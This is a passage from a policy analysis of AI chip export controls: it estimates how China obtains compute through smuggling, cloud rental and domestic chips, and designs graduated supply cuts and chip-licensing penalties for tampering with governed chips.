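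All of this happened within a few weeks, and nobody yet has figures on licences granted or refused.

### Caps, deals and licences compared

| | Country caps (never enforced) | Gulf deals | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a buyer predict its supply? | Yes, up to a published total until the end of 2027 | Partly, once the governments agree | Not in the five countries, unless the buyer is American |
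| How much can US officials decide? | Little below the cap, a lot for approved companies | Almost everything | A lot |
| Does the limit depend on conduct? | Hardly | Yes, through conditions on each approval | Yes, but with no scale |

The caps' greatest strength was predictability. A Malaysian company planning a data centre under the framework knew that BIS would presume approval until the country reached 50,000 H100-equivalents, and could look up how many were left. Under the November rule, the same company might get 200,000 chips or none. It could easily do better than under the caps, but a bank can't lend against the mere possibility of approval, and the frozen deals in Malaysia suggest that this matters. The caps would also have deterred some lenders, because Malaysia's plans were far above 50,000 chips and a project that is certain to run out of chips is no easier to finance than one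 that might.

Discretion lets BIS treat an honest operator in Johor differently from Megaspeed, which a cap can't do, and respond to new methods of evasion without rewriting a formula. But officials can also use it for other purposes. The Gulf licences came with promises of investment in the US, and the November rule appeared during preparations for a summit. If a government thinks that its chip supply depends on trade talks, investment pledges and the timing of presidential visits, it will expect less benefit from making its data centres follow the rules.

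The November rule offers a better basis for proportionality than the caps, which gave India and Malta the same limit regardless of how either behaved. The new rule separates companies from countries. Governments that tolerate evasion could face consequences ranging from new licence requirements to import restrictions, and BIS also mentions temporary export bans for the people and companies involved. Some of these measures are mild and others very severe, so BIS could arrange them in steps, but it has not done so.

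Import restrictions are the most interesting item on the list because they don't depend on the American lead in chips. A country that could buy good enough chips from China might not care about a cut in Nvidia deliveries, but it would still want to sell its goods in the US. However, import restrictions would hurt many people who have nothing to do with data centres and raise prices for American buyers, so the US might hesitate to use them over minor issues.

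BIS could make the rule more predictable without bringing back the caps. It could promise to approve orders below a certain size within a fixed time, as the withdrawn draft seems to have done in part. It could also publish how much future supply an operator would lose at each level of unlicensed service to Chinese companies. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, about four weeks before the 90-day deadline.

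## How can a country get more computing power than its cap allows?

A cap covers only the chips that exporters ship to a country legally. The country can add smuggled chips, rented chips in foreign data centres, chips it bought before the cap began, and chips from other suppliers. It can also get more work out of each chip. Nobody knows how well a country cap would work, because no government has enforced one. The best evidence comes from China, where the US has capped the performance of imported chips since 2022 and mostly refused to license the best ones.

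ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, breaks down the computing power available to China by source.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Mostly sellers' public filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | Simulation based on reported cases |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Makers' reported sales |
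| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Known clusters, plus an allowance for unknown ones |

Legal imports make up only about a sixth of the 2.8 million total. A companion article by ChinaTalk estimated how much computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also arrived at 2.8 million. That method involves even more guesswork, so the match may be partly luck.

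### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 13 times the AI Diffusion Framework's standard country cap and roughly a third of the computing power inside China.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways and blended the results. The first method starts from publicly alleged cases, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, and got 530,000. For the second method, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year, added an amount for buyers who don't use these sellers, and got 700,000.

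The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's central guess, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that reporters and investigators detect about a quarter of it. But it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If the alleged 300,000 were all real, the total would be 3 million at a 10% detection rate and 375,000 at 80%.

Other estimates are similar. The think tank CNAS put the number for 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. It drew partly on 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. The estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for the grey market. ChinaTalk's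 estimate for 2025 also rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single case.

Trade records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices Epoch AI uses for the two largest smuggling cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy around 200,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' customs records often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so the gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it.

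### What the smuggling cases have established

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list, and neither has produced a verdict.

In March 2026 the Department of Justice charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, and two other people with conspiring to sell servers to China illegally. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company and that most were then diverted to China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment's specific figure for servers reaching China is only $510 million. An inquiry led by Supermicro's board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, according to Gerut (2026). Liaw is awaiting trial.

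The other case is Megaspeed, the Singapore company that BIS blacklisted in November 2026. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI lists the missing 50,000, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents, as alleged diversion. They could also have been in storage or at a site Nvidia didn't visit, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China.

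According to the Department of Justice's (2026) timeline of the Megaspeed investigation, the Commerce Department opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company together with Singaporean police. BIS took another 17 months to blacklist Megaspeed, so Nvidia's refusal to sell was a much faster penalty than the government's.

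On 8 December 2026 prosecutors linked the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment* (2026) adds a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, to the Supermicro case. Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers on Megaspeed's behalf, helped arrange their shipment to China, and used front companies to hide who the orders were for. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Shao is a fugitive, and that the department has said it has no evidence that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, broke the law. If the allegation is right, some servers might appear in both of Epoch AI's two largest cases, which would make its list slightly too long.

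Much less smuggling has been through the courts. Epoch AI cites a plea deal over 1,776 H100s sold by a company, Hao Global, which account for about 0.6% of the computing power on Epoch's list. By mid-November 2026 the US had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* describes a further arrest in California. These allegations are unlikely to all be wrong, so large-scale smuggling is very likely, but the published totals are still mostly inference.

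### Renting chips in other countries

A country cap counts the chips inside a country, but not the chips abroad that its people use over a network. China may get more computing power through this remote access than through smuggling. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. The deal was legal, and by TPP it covered about 34,000 H100-equivalents, or two-thirds of a standard country cap.

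ChinaTalk's figure of about a million rented H100-equivalents is the least certain in its table. It combines ranges for known clusters with a guess at how many undiscovered ones exist. The largest known cluster is one in Malaysia that Oracle runs for ByteDance. All four major American cloud providers declined to tell ChinaTalk what share of their chips serves Chinese companies. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower estimate of about 670,000. Its lower bound is based on rentals that journalists have confirmed, and its upper bound on the 9 million H100-equivalents available to rent worldwide.

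Chinese developers can probably use rented chips in distant data centres for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because signals take time to travel between China and the data centre. But the fast links that training needs are among the chips, which are all in the same building, and the developer mostly just sends in data and collects the result. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

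These estimates predate the November 2026 rule, which requires a licence for large rentals to Chinese companies from data centres abroad. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't appear to cover chips that an American company buys and rents out in the US. Tan warned in May that blocking only rentals from data centres abroad would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the US instead. The House has passed a bill that would treat remote access as an export wherever the data centre is, but the bill is not law.

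Rented chips weaken a cap, but they also give the supplier more leverage. A cut in shipments leaves a customer with the chips it already has, but a cloud company can cut off access to rented chips within hours. If a country has 100,000 chips at home and rents 50,000 abroad, a ban on rentals takes away a third of its computing power the same day. Tan points out that the US can use this threat only once, and that China might respond by speeding up its own chip production or restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025.

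### Subsidiaries abroad

Companies can also buy chips through subsidiaries in countries with looser limits. The American headquarters test prevents this only if officials can identify a buyer's ultimate parent. Press reports call Megaspeed the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, describes the company's ownership as a web that may have ties to China. If the largest buyer's ownership is in doubt, the ownership of smaller buyers is probably not much easier to check.

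Chinese companies may also get computing power through their American subsidiaries. A sale to such a subsidiary isn't an export if the chips stay in the US, so according to Tan it falls outside BIS's authority. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a group of senators urged the Commerce Department in November 2026 to deal with these subsidiaries.

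Nobody seems to have a separate figure for chips bought through subsidiaries. Some are counted in estimates of smuggling and others in estimates of rented chips, depending on where they ended up.

To apply a country cap, the supplier would have to decide whether to count chips by location or by owner. If it counts by location, a Malaysian company can build a data centre in Thailand and use up Thailand's cap instead of Malaysia's. If it counts by owner, an American-owned data centre in Malaysia doesn't use Malaysia's cap at all, even though the Malaysian government could seize it.

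### Stockpiling before a cap starts

Buyers can stock up between the announcement of a cap and the date it takes effect. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, two months before exporters had to comply with the AI Diffusion Framework. That was 366% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. If an H100 and its share of the server cost $35,000, $1.87 billion would buy about 54,000 H100s, more than Malaysia's three-year cap.

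The figures suggest that buyers brought some purchases forward because of the cap, but don't show how many. Malaysia was building data centres quickly anyway, and some of the systems may have been ordinary servers or on their way to China.

A stockpile doesn't last long because the market is growing so fast. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a country that bought 100,000 H100-equivalents last year needs 250,000 this year and 625,000 next year to keep its share of new supply. To cover both years in advance, it would have to buy 875,000, nearly nine times as many as last year. Few buyers could afford that many, and Nvidia probably couldn't fill the order.

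The supplier can shorten the notice period, as BIS did with its November 2026 rule, but short notice is harder on honest companies that have signed contracts.

### Chips from China and other suppliers

Chinese companies are the main alternative to American suppliers. ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei has supplied about 1.25 million AI chips in total, equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. Alibaba's chip unit is next with about 70,000 H100 equivalents, then Cambricon with 44,000, and Hygon and Baidu with about 26,000 each. The H100 equivalents are based on the makers' specifications, and nobody has thoroughly tested whether the chips meet them.

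All this is small compared with American output. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in chips it makes with Google, more than double the total ChinaTalk gives for all Chinese makers over several years.

Countries outside China can expect to get very few Chinese AI chips for now. Tan describes a severe near-term shortage for export. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Huawei chips by 2026, which her office then retracted. Even if all 3,000 had been Huawei's better model, they would have matched only about 2,300 H100s, or less than 5% of the standard country cap. Switching is also difficult because developers have written their software for Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI describes the Chinese alternatives as unstable and poorly documented.

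A country with its own chip industry can also use domestic chips, which a cap on American chips does not limit. Chinese-made chips already provide about half the computing power inside China, according to ChinaTalk's figures.

### More work from each chip

A developer short of chips has a strong reason to use them efficiently, as DeepSeek did with its H800s. If it raises their average output from 40% of the theoretical peak to 50%, 50,000 chips do the work that 62,500 did before. Better training methods can matter more. If they halve the computing power needed for a given model every year, then after two years a country with 50,000 chips can train a model that would have needed 200,000 at the start.

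Ansari lists such gains among the main threats to any policy that relies on limiting computing power. They matter less if the cap is meant to keep a country behind the leading developers, who can use the same methods on many more chips. But a fixed cap meant to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach becomes less effective every year. So does a total cutoff, because the country can improve its methods on the chips it already has.

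### Does a partial limit leak more than a total cutoff?

A partial limit and a total cutoff push buyers towards the same channels, but not equally hard.

| Channel | Partial limit | Total cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Less demand, but legal chips provide cover | More demand, but every new chip is suspicious |
| Renting abroad | Open unless the supplier restricts it separately | The same, with more demand |
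| Subsidiaries | Useful once the cap is full | Useful from the first chip |
| Stockpiling | Can continue slowly under the cap | Ends when the cutoff starts |
| Rival suppliers | Compete with American chips | Have the market to themselves |
| Better methods | Apply to old and new chips | Apply to old chips only |

Some evidence suggests that tighter limits increase demand for smuggled chips. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in about three months after the US stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025. Epoch AI found that grey-market demand seemed to fall when the US lifted the restriction in July. But the most popular smuggled chip was the B200, which is far more powerful than the H20 and was just becoming widely available, so some of the smuggling would probably have happened anyway.

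The idea that legal chips hide illegal ones is reasonable but mostly untested. An inspector who finds an H200 in a country that may receive none knows that something is wrong, but if 50,000 may enter, the inspector has to check whether this is one of them. However, the Megaspeed case suggests that legal trade in other countries can also provide cover. Megaspeed imported its chips into Southeast Asia, where there was no cap, so the near-total ban on such chips in China didn't make the imports look suspicious. A cap on each country along the route would have reduced this cover, since Megaspeed alone imported 136,000 GPUs.

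A capped buyer also still has deliveries to lose, but no chip supplier has tested whether this changes a government's behaviour.

The evidence is mixed on whether a partial limit gives a country less reason to build its own chips. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years when they can get them. The Chinese government has discouraged buying them. Tan reports that it requires technology companies to use more domestic chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026 when it halted production to wait for Chinese import approvals. But China had seen the US tighten its limits several times, and it might respond differently to a cap it expected to last.

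### What a supplier would have to measure

A supplier can administer a cap on legal imports just by adding up licences. To know how much computing power a country has, the supplier must also find out where the chips are, who owns them and how many still work.

| Quantity | What a supplier can check today | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments | Licences, exporters' reports and customs records | Smuggled and re-exported chips |
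| Location | Inspections, and electricity use at large sites | Chips moved between visits |
| Ownership | Company filings and licence applications | Hidden parent companies |
| Users | Cloud companies' billing records | Private data centres, and customers who use several clouds |
| Retired chips | Very little | False claims that chips have broken |

Shipments are the easiest to track, but two countries' records of them can still differ by billions of dollars, as the Malaysian figures show. The US asked Malaysia in 2025 to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). This would help track imports, but a government that wanted more chips than its cap allowed could not be relied on to count them accurately.

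Checking where chips are is harder. Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's equipment shows that a supplier can take an inventory if the owner lets it in. Between visits, electricity use offers a rough check, which Ansari rates as ready to use for detecting large clusters. A cluster of 50,000 H100s uses too much electricity to hide easily. But removing 1,000 chips from a 100-megawatt data centre cuts its electricity use by only 1.4%, and a week of lighter use could cause the same drop. Power readings also can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

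Public estimates of who owns AI chips rely largely on company disclosures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* combines these disclosures with analysts' estimates, but it tracks who owns chips rather than who uses them. The best source on use is the billing records that cloud companies already keep. Ansari also cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work.

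It is hard to know how much computing power a country already has. Pilz and colleagues' partial dataset put China's share of the world's AI supercomputer capacity at 15%, while Epoch AI's later estimate from customs records is about 10%. Customs records leave out smuggled and domestically made chips, which matter a great deal for China. A supplier that wanted to cut a country's total computing power by a fixed percentage wouldn't know the starting total with much confidence.

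Retired chips may be the most neglected part of the count. ChinaTalk's total includes every chip China has acquired, even those that have since burned out. Miscounting retired chips can also let a country exceed a cap that allows it to replace broken ones, as the framework's did. If a country with 50,000 chips falsely reports that 10% fail each year, it can import an extra 15,000 over three years while appearing to stay within its limit. The supplier could prevent this by asking for each failed chip back before shipping a replacement.

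## How could supply be cut in steps after tampering with governed chips?

Researchers who design international agreements on AI chips have written much more about detecting violations than about punishing them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the technical measures in eight proposed agreements. Four include kill switches, three include operating licences that chips must renew, and three include export controls on AI chips. The comparison leaves out penalties, which the paper treats as a job for an agreement's institutions.

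### Penalties in published proposals

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to be able to pause the training of dangerously powerful models by restricting access to chips. They would classify buyers and set quotas for each one. Buyers that resold chips without permission, failed to report their use or stockpiled too many could face fines, suspended export privileges, or the loss of firmware updates and design software. A regulator could also penalize violations in steps by lowering a buyer's quota, but the paper doesn't suggest how far to lower it or how long a suspension should last.

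*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from MIRI that the US and China would lead. Chip sales to members would have a presumption of approval, and sales to everyone else a presumption of denial. A member accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the treaty's executive council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the member give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend sabotage or military action as a last resort. The draft has no scale that links these responses to particular violations.

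In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which suppliers would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to member countries that follow an international agency's safety rules. A country that broke the rules would lose access, and suppliers could reassess once it complied again. The agreement has no intermediate status, so suppliers would have to either overlook a small violation or cut the country off.

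*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, comes closest to describing a graduated response, for cases where the evidence is ambiguous. Inspectors could ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, they could demand that the country switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. Finally, the enforcing countries could impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, so that a country can't commit a serious violation through many ambiguous ones. The paper doesn't specify how large these partial penalties should be.

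*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also calls for clearly communicated escalation ladders, but its deterrent is sabotage rather than a cut in chip supply.

### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below is an illustration, with round percentages to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100-equivalents and is due 100,000 more each year, so it expects to have 300,000 after two years. Suppose also that the penalty starts immediately, no chips wear out, and the country can't buy from anyone else.

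| Finding | Response | Installed base after two years | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | Normal deliveries | 300,000 | 0% |
| Unexplained broken seal | Inspection, and a pause in deliveries to that site | 300,000 if inspectors clear the site | 0% |
| Confirmed tampering at one site | 25% cut for one year | 275,000 | 8% |
| Repeated or state-directed tampering | 75% cut and a performance cap for at least two years | 150,000 | 50% |
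| Refusal of inspection | Total denial | 100,000 | 67% |

If the site with the broken seal was due 10,000 chips a year and the pause lasted the full two years, the country would have 280,000.

Severe cuts cause a larger percentage shortfall when a country's existing chips wear out. Scher and colleagues say AI chips typically last only a few years. If a quarter of the original 100,000 chips wear out each year, the country would have 250,000 after two years without a penalty. The one-year cut would leave it 10% below that number, the 75% cut 60% below and total denial 80% below.

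The performance cap changes which chips the country can use to fill its quota, but not the total, because the quota already counts computing power. At the 75% step, the country gets 25,000 H100-equivalents a year, which it could take as about 6,600 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. If the cap is set at the level of the H100, the country needs 25,000 chips, which require more electricity and networking. The supplier may also have no suitable chip to sell if manufacturers have stopped making the older ones.

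The penalty for refusing inspection is deliberately larger than the penalty for the worst proven tampering. If refusal brought only a 50% cut, a government that expected inspectors to find state-directed tampering would keep them out. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, others can presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, and that an agreement could make refusal a violation in itself.

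Even innocent governments may have reasons to refuse an inspection, such as military secrets in the same building. The MIRI draft gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, but it lets the country approve the inspectors and limits such inspections to 20 a year. A supplier could offer similar protections and cut off all chips only if the country hasn't admitted inspectors by the deadline.

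### Choosing the triggers and the evidence

A trigger works best if inspectors can observe it. They can see a broken seal, count missing chips or report that a guard turned them away, but they will rarely find proof that a government ordered the tampering. The supplier could therefore base the 75% step on facts that are easier to establish, such as tampering at a government-owned site or at three sites within two years.

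Belfield suggests that inspectors check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring features. If 100 of a site's 10,000 chips show such signs, a random check of 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only ten do, the chance drops to about 26%. Sampling is therefore good at finding large violations, which matter most for training big models.

How much evidence the supplier needs for a step can depend on how easily it can undo that step. It can pause deliveries to a site on suspicion alone, because it can send the chips later. Before a 25% cut, it should have firmer evidence, such as a finding by a laboratory that neither side controls. Firmer evidence also makes the cut easier to defend to allies, who will want to see it before they join.

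### Size, length and the way back

A fixed 25% cut is easy to announce but doesn't vary with the size of the violation. A country due to receive 100,000 chips loses 25,000 whether someone tampered with 1,000 chips or 40,000. If using a chip for a forbidden purpose is worth as much to the violator as getting one more chip, the penalty for tampering with 1,000 chips is 25 times the gain. But the gain from tampering with 40,000 chips exceeds the penalty, even if the supplier is certain to catch and punish the violation.

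The supplier could instead withhold three new chips for every tampered one. The country would lose 3,000 chips in the small case and 120,000 in the large one, which is all of one year's deliveries and a fifth of the next. Under the same assumption about value and the earlier deterrence condition, this deters tampering if the chance that it is both detected and punished is above one in three. The supplier would need a reasonable estimate of how many chips were affected, which it could get by random sampling.

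A percentage cut also has to be large enough to affect the users who matter. The government's main AI project in the earlier example needed 40,000 new chips. The 25% cut would not affect it, but the 75% cut would leave it 15,000 short even if it got every chip supplied.

How much a cut hurts also depends on whether the supplier later delivers the withheld chips. If it delivers the missing 25,000 in the second year, the country is back at 300,000 and has suffered only a delay. That is appropriate after a false alarm, but after confirmed tampering the country should lose the chips for good.

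A cut with a fixed end date gives the country no reason to repair the damage early, while one with no end date may make it give up and look for other suppliers. The supplier could instead set a minimum length for the cut and publish the conditions for easing it afterwards. For example, it could reduce the 75% cut to 25% after a year if the country hands over the tampered chips and passes every inspection. The country would then have 200,000 chips after two years, 50,000 more than if the cut had stayed at 75%.

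Under the MIRI draft, any country that takes one of the harsher measures must publish the measure's purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending it. The same rule would suit a cut in chip supply, because a government is more likely to meet the conditions if it knows what they are.

### A false alarm

Cutting supply in steps works well when damage is accidental. Suppose a technician accidentally damages a seal at a site due 10,000 chips this year, and inspectors need 60 days to work out what happened. About 1,600 chips arrive late, and the country still has 300,000 chips after two years.

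Pausing deliveries only to the affected site limits the harm from a false alarm. If an honest country has 20 sites, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 64%. A supplier that cut national deliveries over every broken seal would punish that country in about two years out of three.

A broken seal that nobody can explain is harder to deal with. If the supplier resumes deliveries, cheaters learn that they lose very little when the evidence is ambiguous, but if it keeps the pause in place, an honest operator could lose its supply indefinitely.

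One compromise is to resume deliveries after 90 days but inspect the site more often. In an earlier example, inspectors found damaged seals in 50% of countries that cheated and 10% of those that didn't. If the same rates applied to each inspection, three inspections would all find damaged seals 12.5% of the time if the country was cheating and 0.1% of the time if it wasn't. That would be strong evidence of cheating if the incidents were independent, but they might not be, because one careless maintenance contractor could break all three seals.

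### A rogue company

Now suppose a company tampers with its 10,000 chips without the government's knowledge. The company was due 5,000 new chips this year. The 25% cut takes 25,000 chips from the country, so at least 20,000 of them would have gone to universities, hospitals and other companies that did nothing wrong.

It would be fairer to first stop deliveries to the company that tampered with the chips. The supplier could then waive the cut to the country's supply if the government closes the site within, say, 60 days and hands over the chips. Without a waiver, even a government that had no part in the tampering would have a reason to hide it.

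Governments sometimes help in such cases. Malaysia did so after the US blacklisted Megaspeed, although the US had not threatened to cut Malaysia's whole supply over it.

But a waiver also lets a government tamper through companies and then deny responsibility. The supplier could limit this by granting only one waiver every few years and treating further cases as repeated tampering. That would sometimes punish a government that had only supervised its companies poorly, which may be acceptable if the supplier also wants better supervision.

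### A government that has already stockpiled chips

Stepped supply cuts are least effective against a government that built up a large stock of chips before it started tampering. A government that starts with 500,000 chips instead of 100,000 would expect to have 700,000 after two years. The 25% cut for a year would leave it less than 4% short of that total, the 75% cut 21% short, and total denial 29% short.

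Under total denial, it still has 500,000 working chips. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, these would take about six days to complete the 10²⁶ operations that the AI Diffusion Framework used to identify frontier models.

Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations quickly make them obsolete. This is a good argument about companies that need to stay at the frontier for years, because at the recent rate of improvement, 500,000 chips match about 190,000 new ones after two years. It is weaker for a government that wants to train one dangerous model soon, since it can finish long before its chips are out of date.

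The supplier may not know that the stockpile exists. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures covering 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellites can reliably find facilities that use more than about ten megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A government could therefore try to hide a stockpile by spreading it across many small buildings.

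Spreading out deliveries would slow the build-up, but once the chips are there, the supplier needs a penalty that reaches the installed base.

### Limiting chips already installed

If a chip's owner had to keep renewing an operating licence, the supplier would have some control over the chip after delivery. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an authority could refuse to renew a licence if, for example, someone had moved the chip to a prohibited country.

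The quickest version would use firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), Petrie aims for a system that manufacturers could deploy within a year, ideally by updating chips they have already sold. It would only switch each chip on or off, but a supplier could impose a partial penalty by renewing licences for only three chips out of four. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder option, in which a chip without a current licence keeps running at reduced capacity.

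*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the licence checks into the chip's circuits, which is more secure but requires new chips. The chip would stop working unless it had recently received approval, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to an offline chip in an unknown location. Licences would last at least a few days so that a network failure wouldn't shut down honest users' chips.

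To compare a 25% limit on licences with a 25% cut in deliveries, suppose that each lasts a year and that the country again starts with 100,000 chips and receives new ones at a steady rate. A chip-year is one chip running for one year.

| Penalty | Lost in year one | Lost in year two | Chips running after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of deliveries withheld | 12,500 chip-years | 25,000 chip-years | 275,000 |
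| 25% of all licences refused | 37,500 chip-years | 0 | 300,000 |

Both penalties deprive the country of 37,500 chip-years over two years. The licence limit takes effect within days and ends completely when the supplier lifts it. The delivery cut takes effect slowly, and the country keeps losing 25,000 chip-years annually for as long as the missing chips would have lasted. The licence limit is clearly better for responding quickly to a dangerous training run.

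The licence limit also works on chips already stockpiled. Refusing a quarter of the licences for 500,000 chips would stop 125,000 of them from running, far more than any cut in one year's deliveries could withhold.

A licence limit would affect only chips whose safeguards were still intact. In the worst case, it would stop a hospital's chips while a secret project's kept running, so the supplier also needs to be able to cut deliveries. Ansari also warns that chips with mature built-in metering are still years away.

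Buyers may also refuse to depend on chips that a foreign government can switch off. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action that works through the chips. This would reassure buyers that no single government could stop their data centres during a trade dispute.

A supplier could also demand that the country hand over some of its existing chips, as the MIRI draft allows. Checking compliance would be relatively simple. Baker and colleagues note that a ceiling on the chips someone owns requires only declarations and a search for hidden clusters, with no need to monitor what the chips are doing. But this penalty requires the government's cooperation, which a government that has been tampering on purpose is unlikely to give.

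### Who decides when there are several suppliers?

If several countries supply chips or the machines to make them, they need a rule for imposing cuts. Suppose five suppliers vote independently, each with an 80% chance of supporting a justified cut and a 20% chance of supporting an unjustified one.

| Votes needed | Chance of a justified cut | Chance of an unjustified cut |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 94% | 6% |
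| All five | 33% | 0.03% |

Requiring a unanimous vote protects innocent countries very well but lets two-thirds of violators escape. A majority vote is much more likely to lead to action. Allies share intelligence and influence each other, so real votes wouldn't be independent, but the trade-off would remain.

The suppliers could have the pause and the 25% cut start automatically when inspectors report certain facts, unless a majority votes to stop them. They could require four votes out of five for the 75% cut. This would make mild penalties nearly certain without letting a narrow majority impose a severe one.

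Under the MIRI draft, inspecting a suspected site requires the consent of the whole executive council, whose first members would be the US and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The rule may be necessary to get both countries to join, but it would make the treaty's penalties less effective against them than against other countries.

A licensing system also has to set how many countries must approve a chip's use. If five countries hold keys and a chip needs approval from all of them, any one can shut it down. Shutting it down takes three refusals if the chip needs only three approvals. Scher and colleagues mention licensing by several countries as a way to disable the chips of a country that withdraws from the treaty, but they leave it out of their draft.

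Suppliers might also abandon an agreement. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart describe a shared list of countries that could buy chips only with an international authority's permission. They think such an arrangement would be hard to protect against a member that later decides to break it. Small cuts are especially vulnerable because a supplier that broke the agreement could cancel a 25% cut by selling only 25,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 100,000 to cancel total denial.

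### Would the supplier keep to its own ladder?

Every step costs the supplier sales. At $25,000 per H100-equivalent, the 25% cut would lose it $625 million a year, the 75% cut about $1.9 billion and total denial $2.5 billion. The real loss may be much smaller when chips are scarce, because the manufacturer can sell the withheld chips to someone else. This makes the threat of a cut more believable in a shortage than in a glut.

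Chipmakers would probably lobby against the larger cuts. Nvidia lobbied against the AI Diffusion Framework and for H200 sales to China. The supplier could encourage some lobbying for the cuts by promising the withheld chips to buyers that followed the rules. Those buyers would then want the penalty to go ahead, but they would also gain from falsely accusing a competitor.

A new government may not honour its predecessor's threats, just as the Trump administration dropped the framework it inherited. A one-year cut will often end before the next election, but a longer one may not, and the punished country might decide to wait for a change of government. If the steps were written into a law or treaty, a new government would have to change them openly. They could also be written into the sales contracts, with the manufacturer agreeing in advance to stop deliveries if inspectors reported tampering.

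The US can reach most advanced chips made abroad through its foreign direct product rule, but it still needs allies to enforce the cuts and not replace the lost supply themselves. Some allies have the legal power to restrict chip technology. According to CSIS, the Netherlands used a public-security clause in EU law to control chipmaking machines in 2023, and Japan used a 1949 trade law to control 23 types of equipment.

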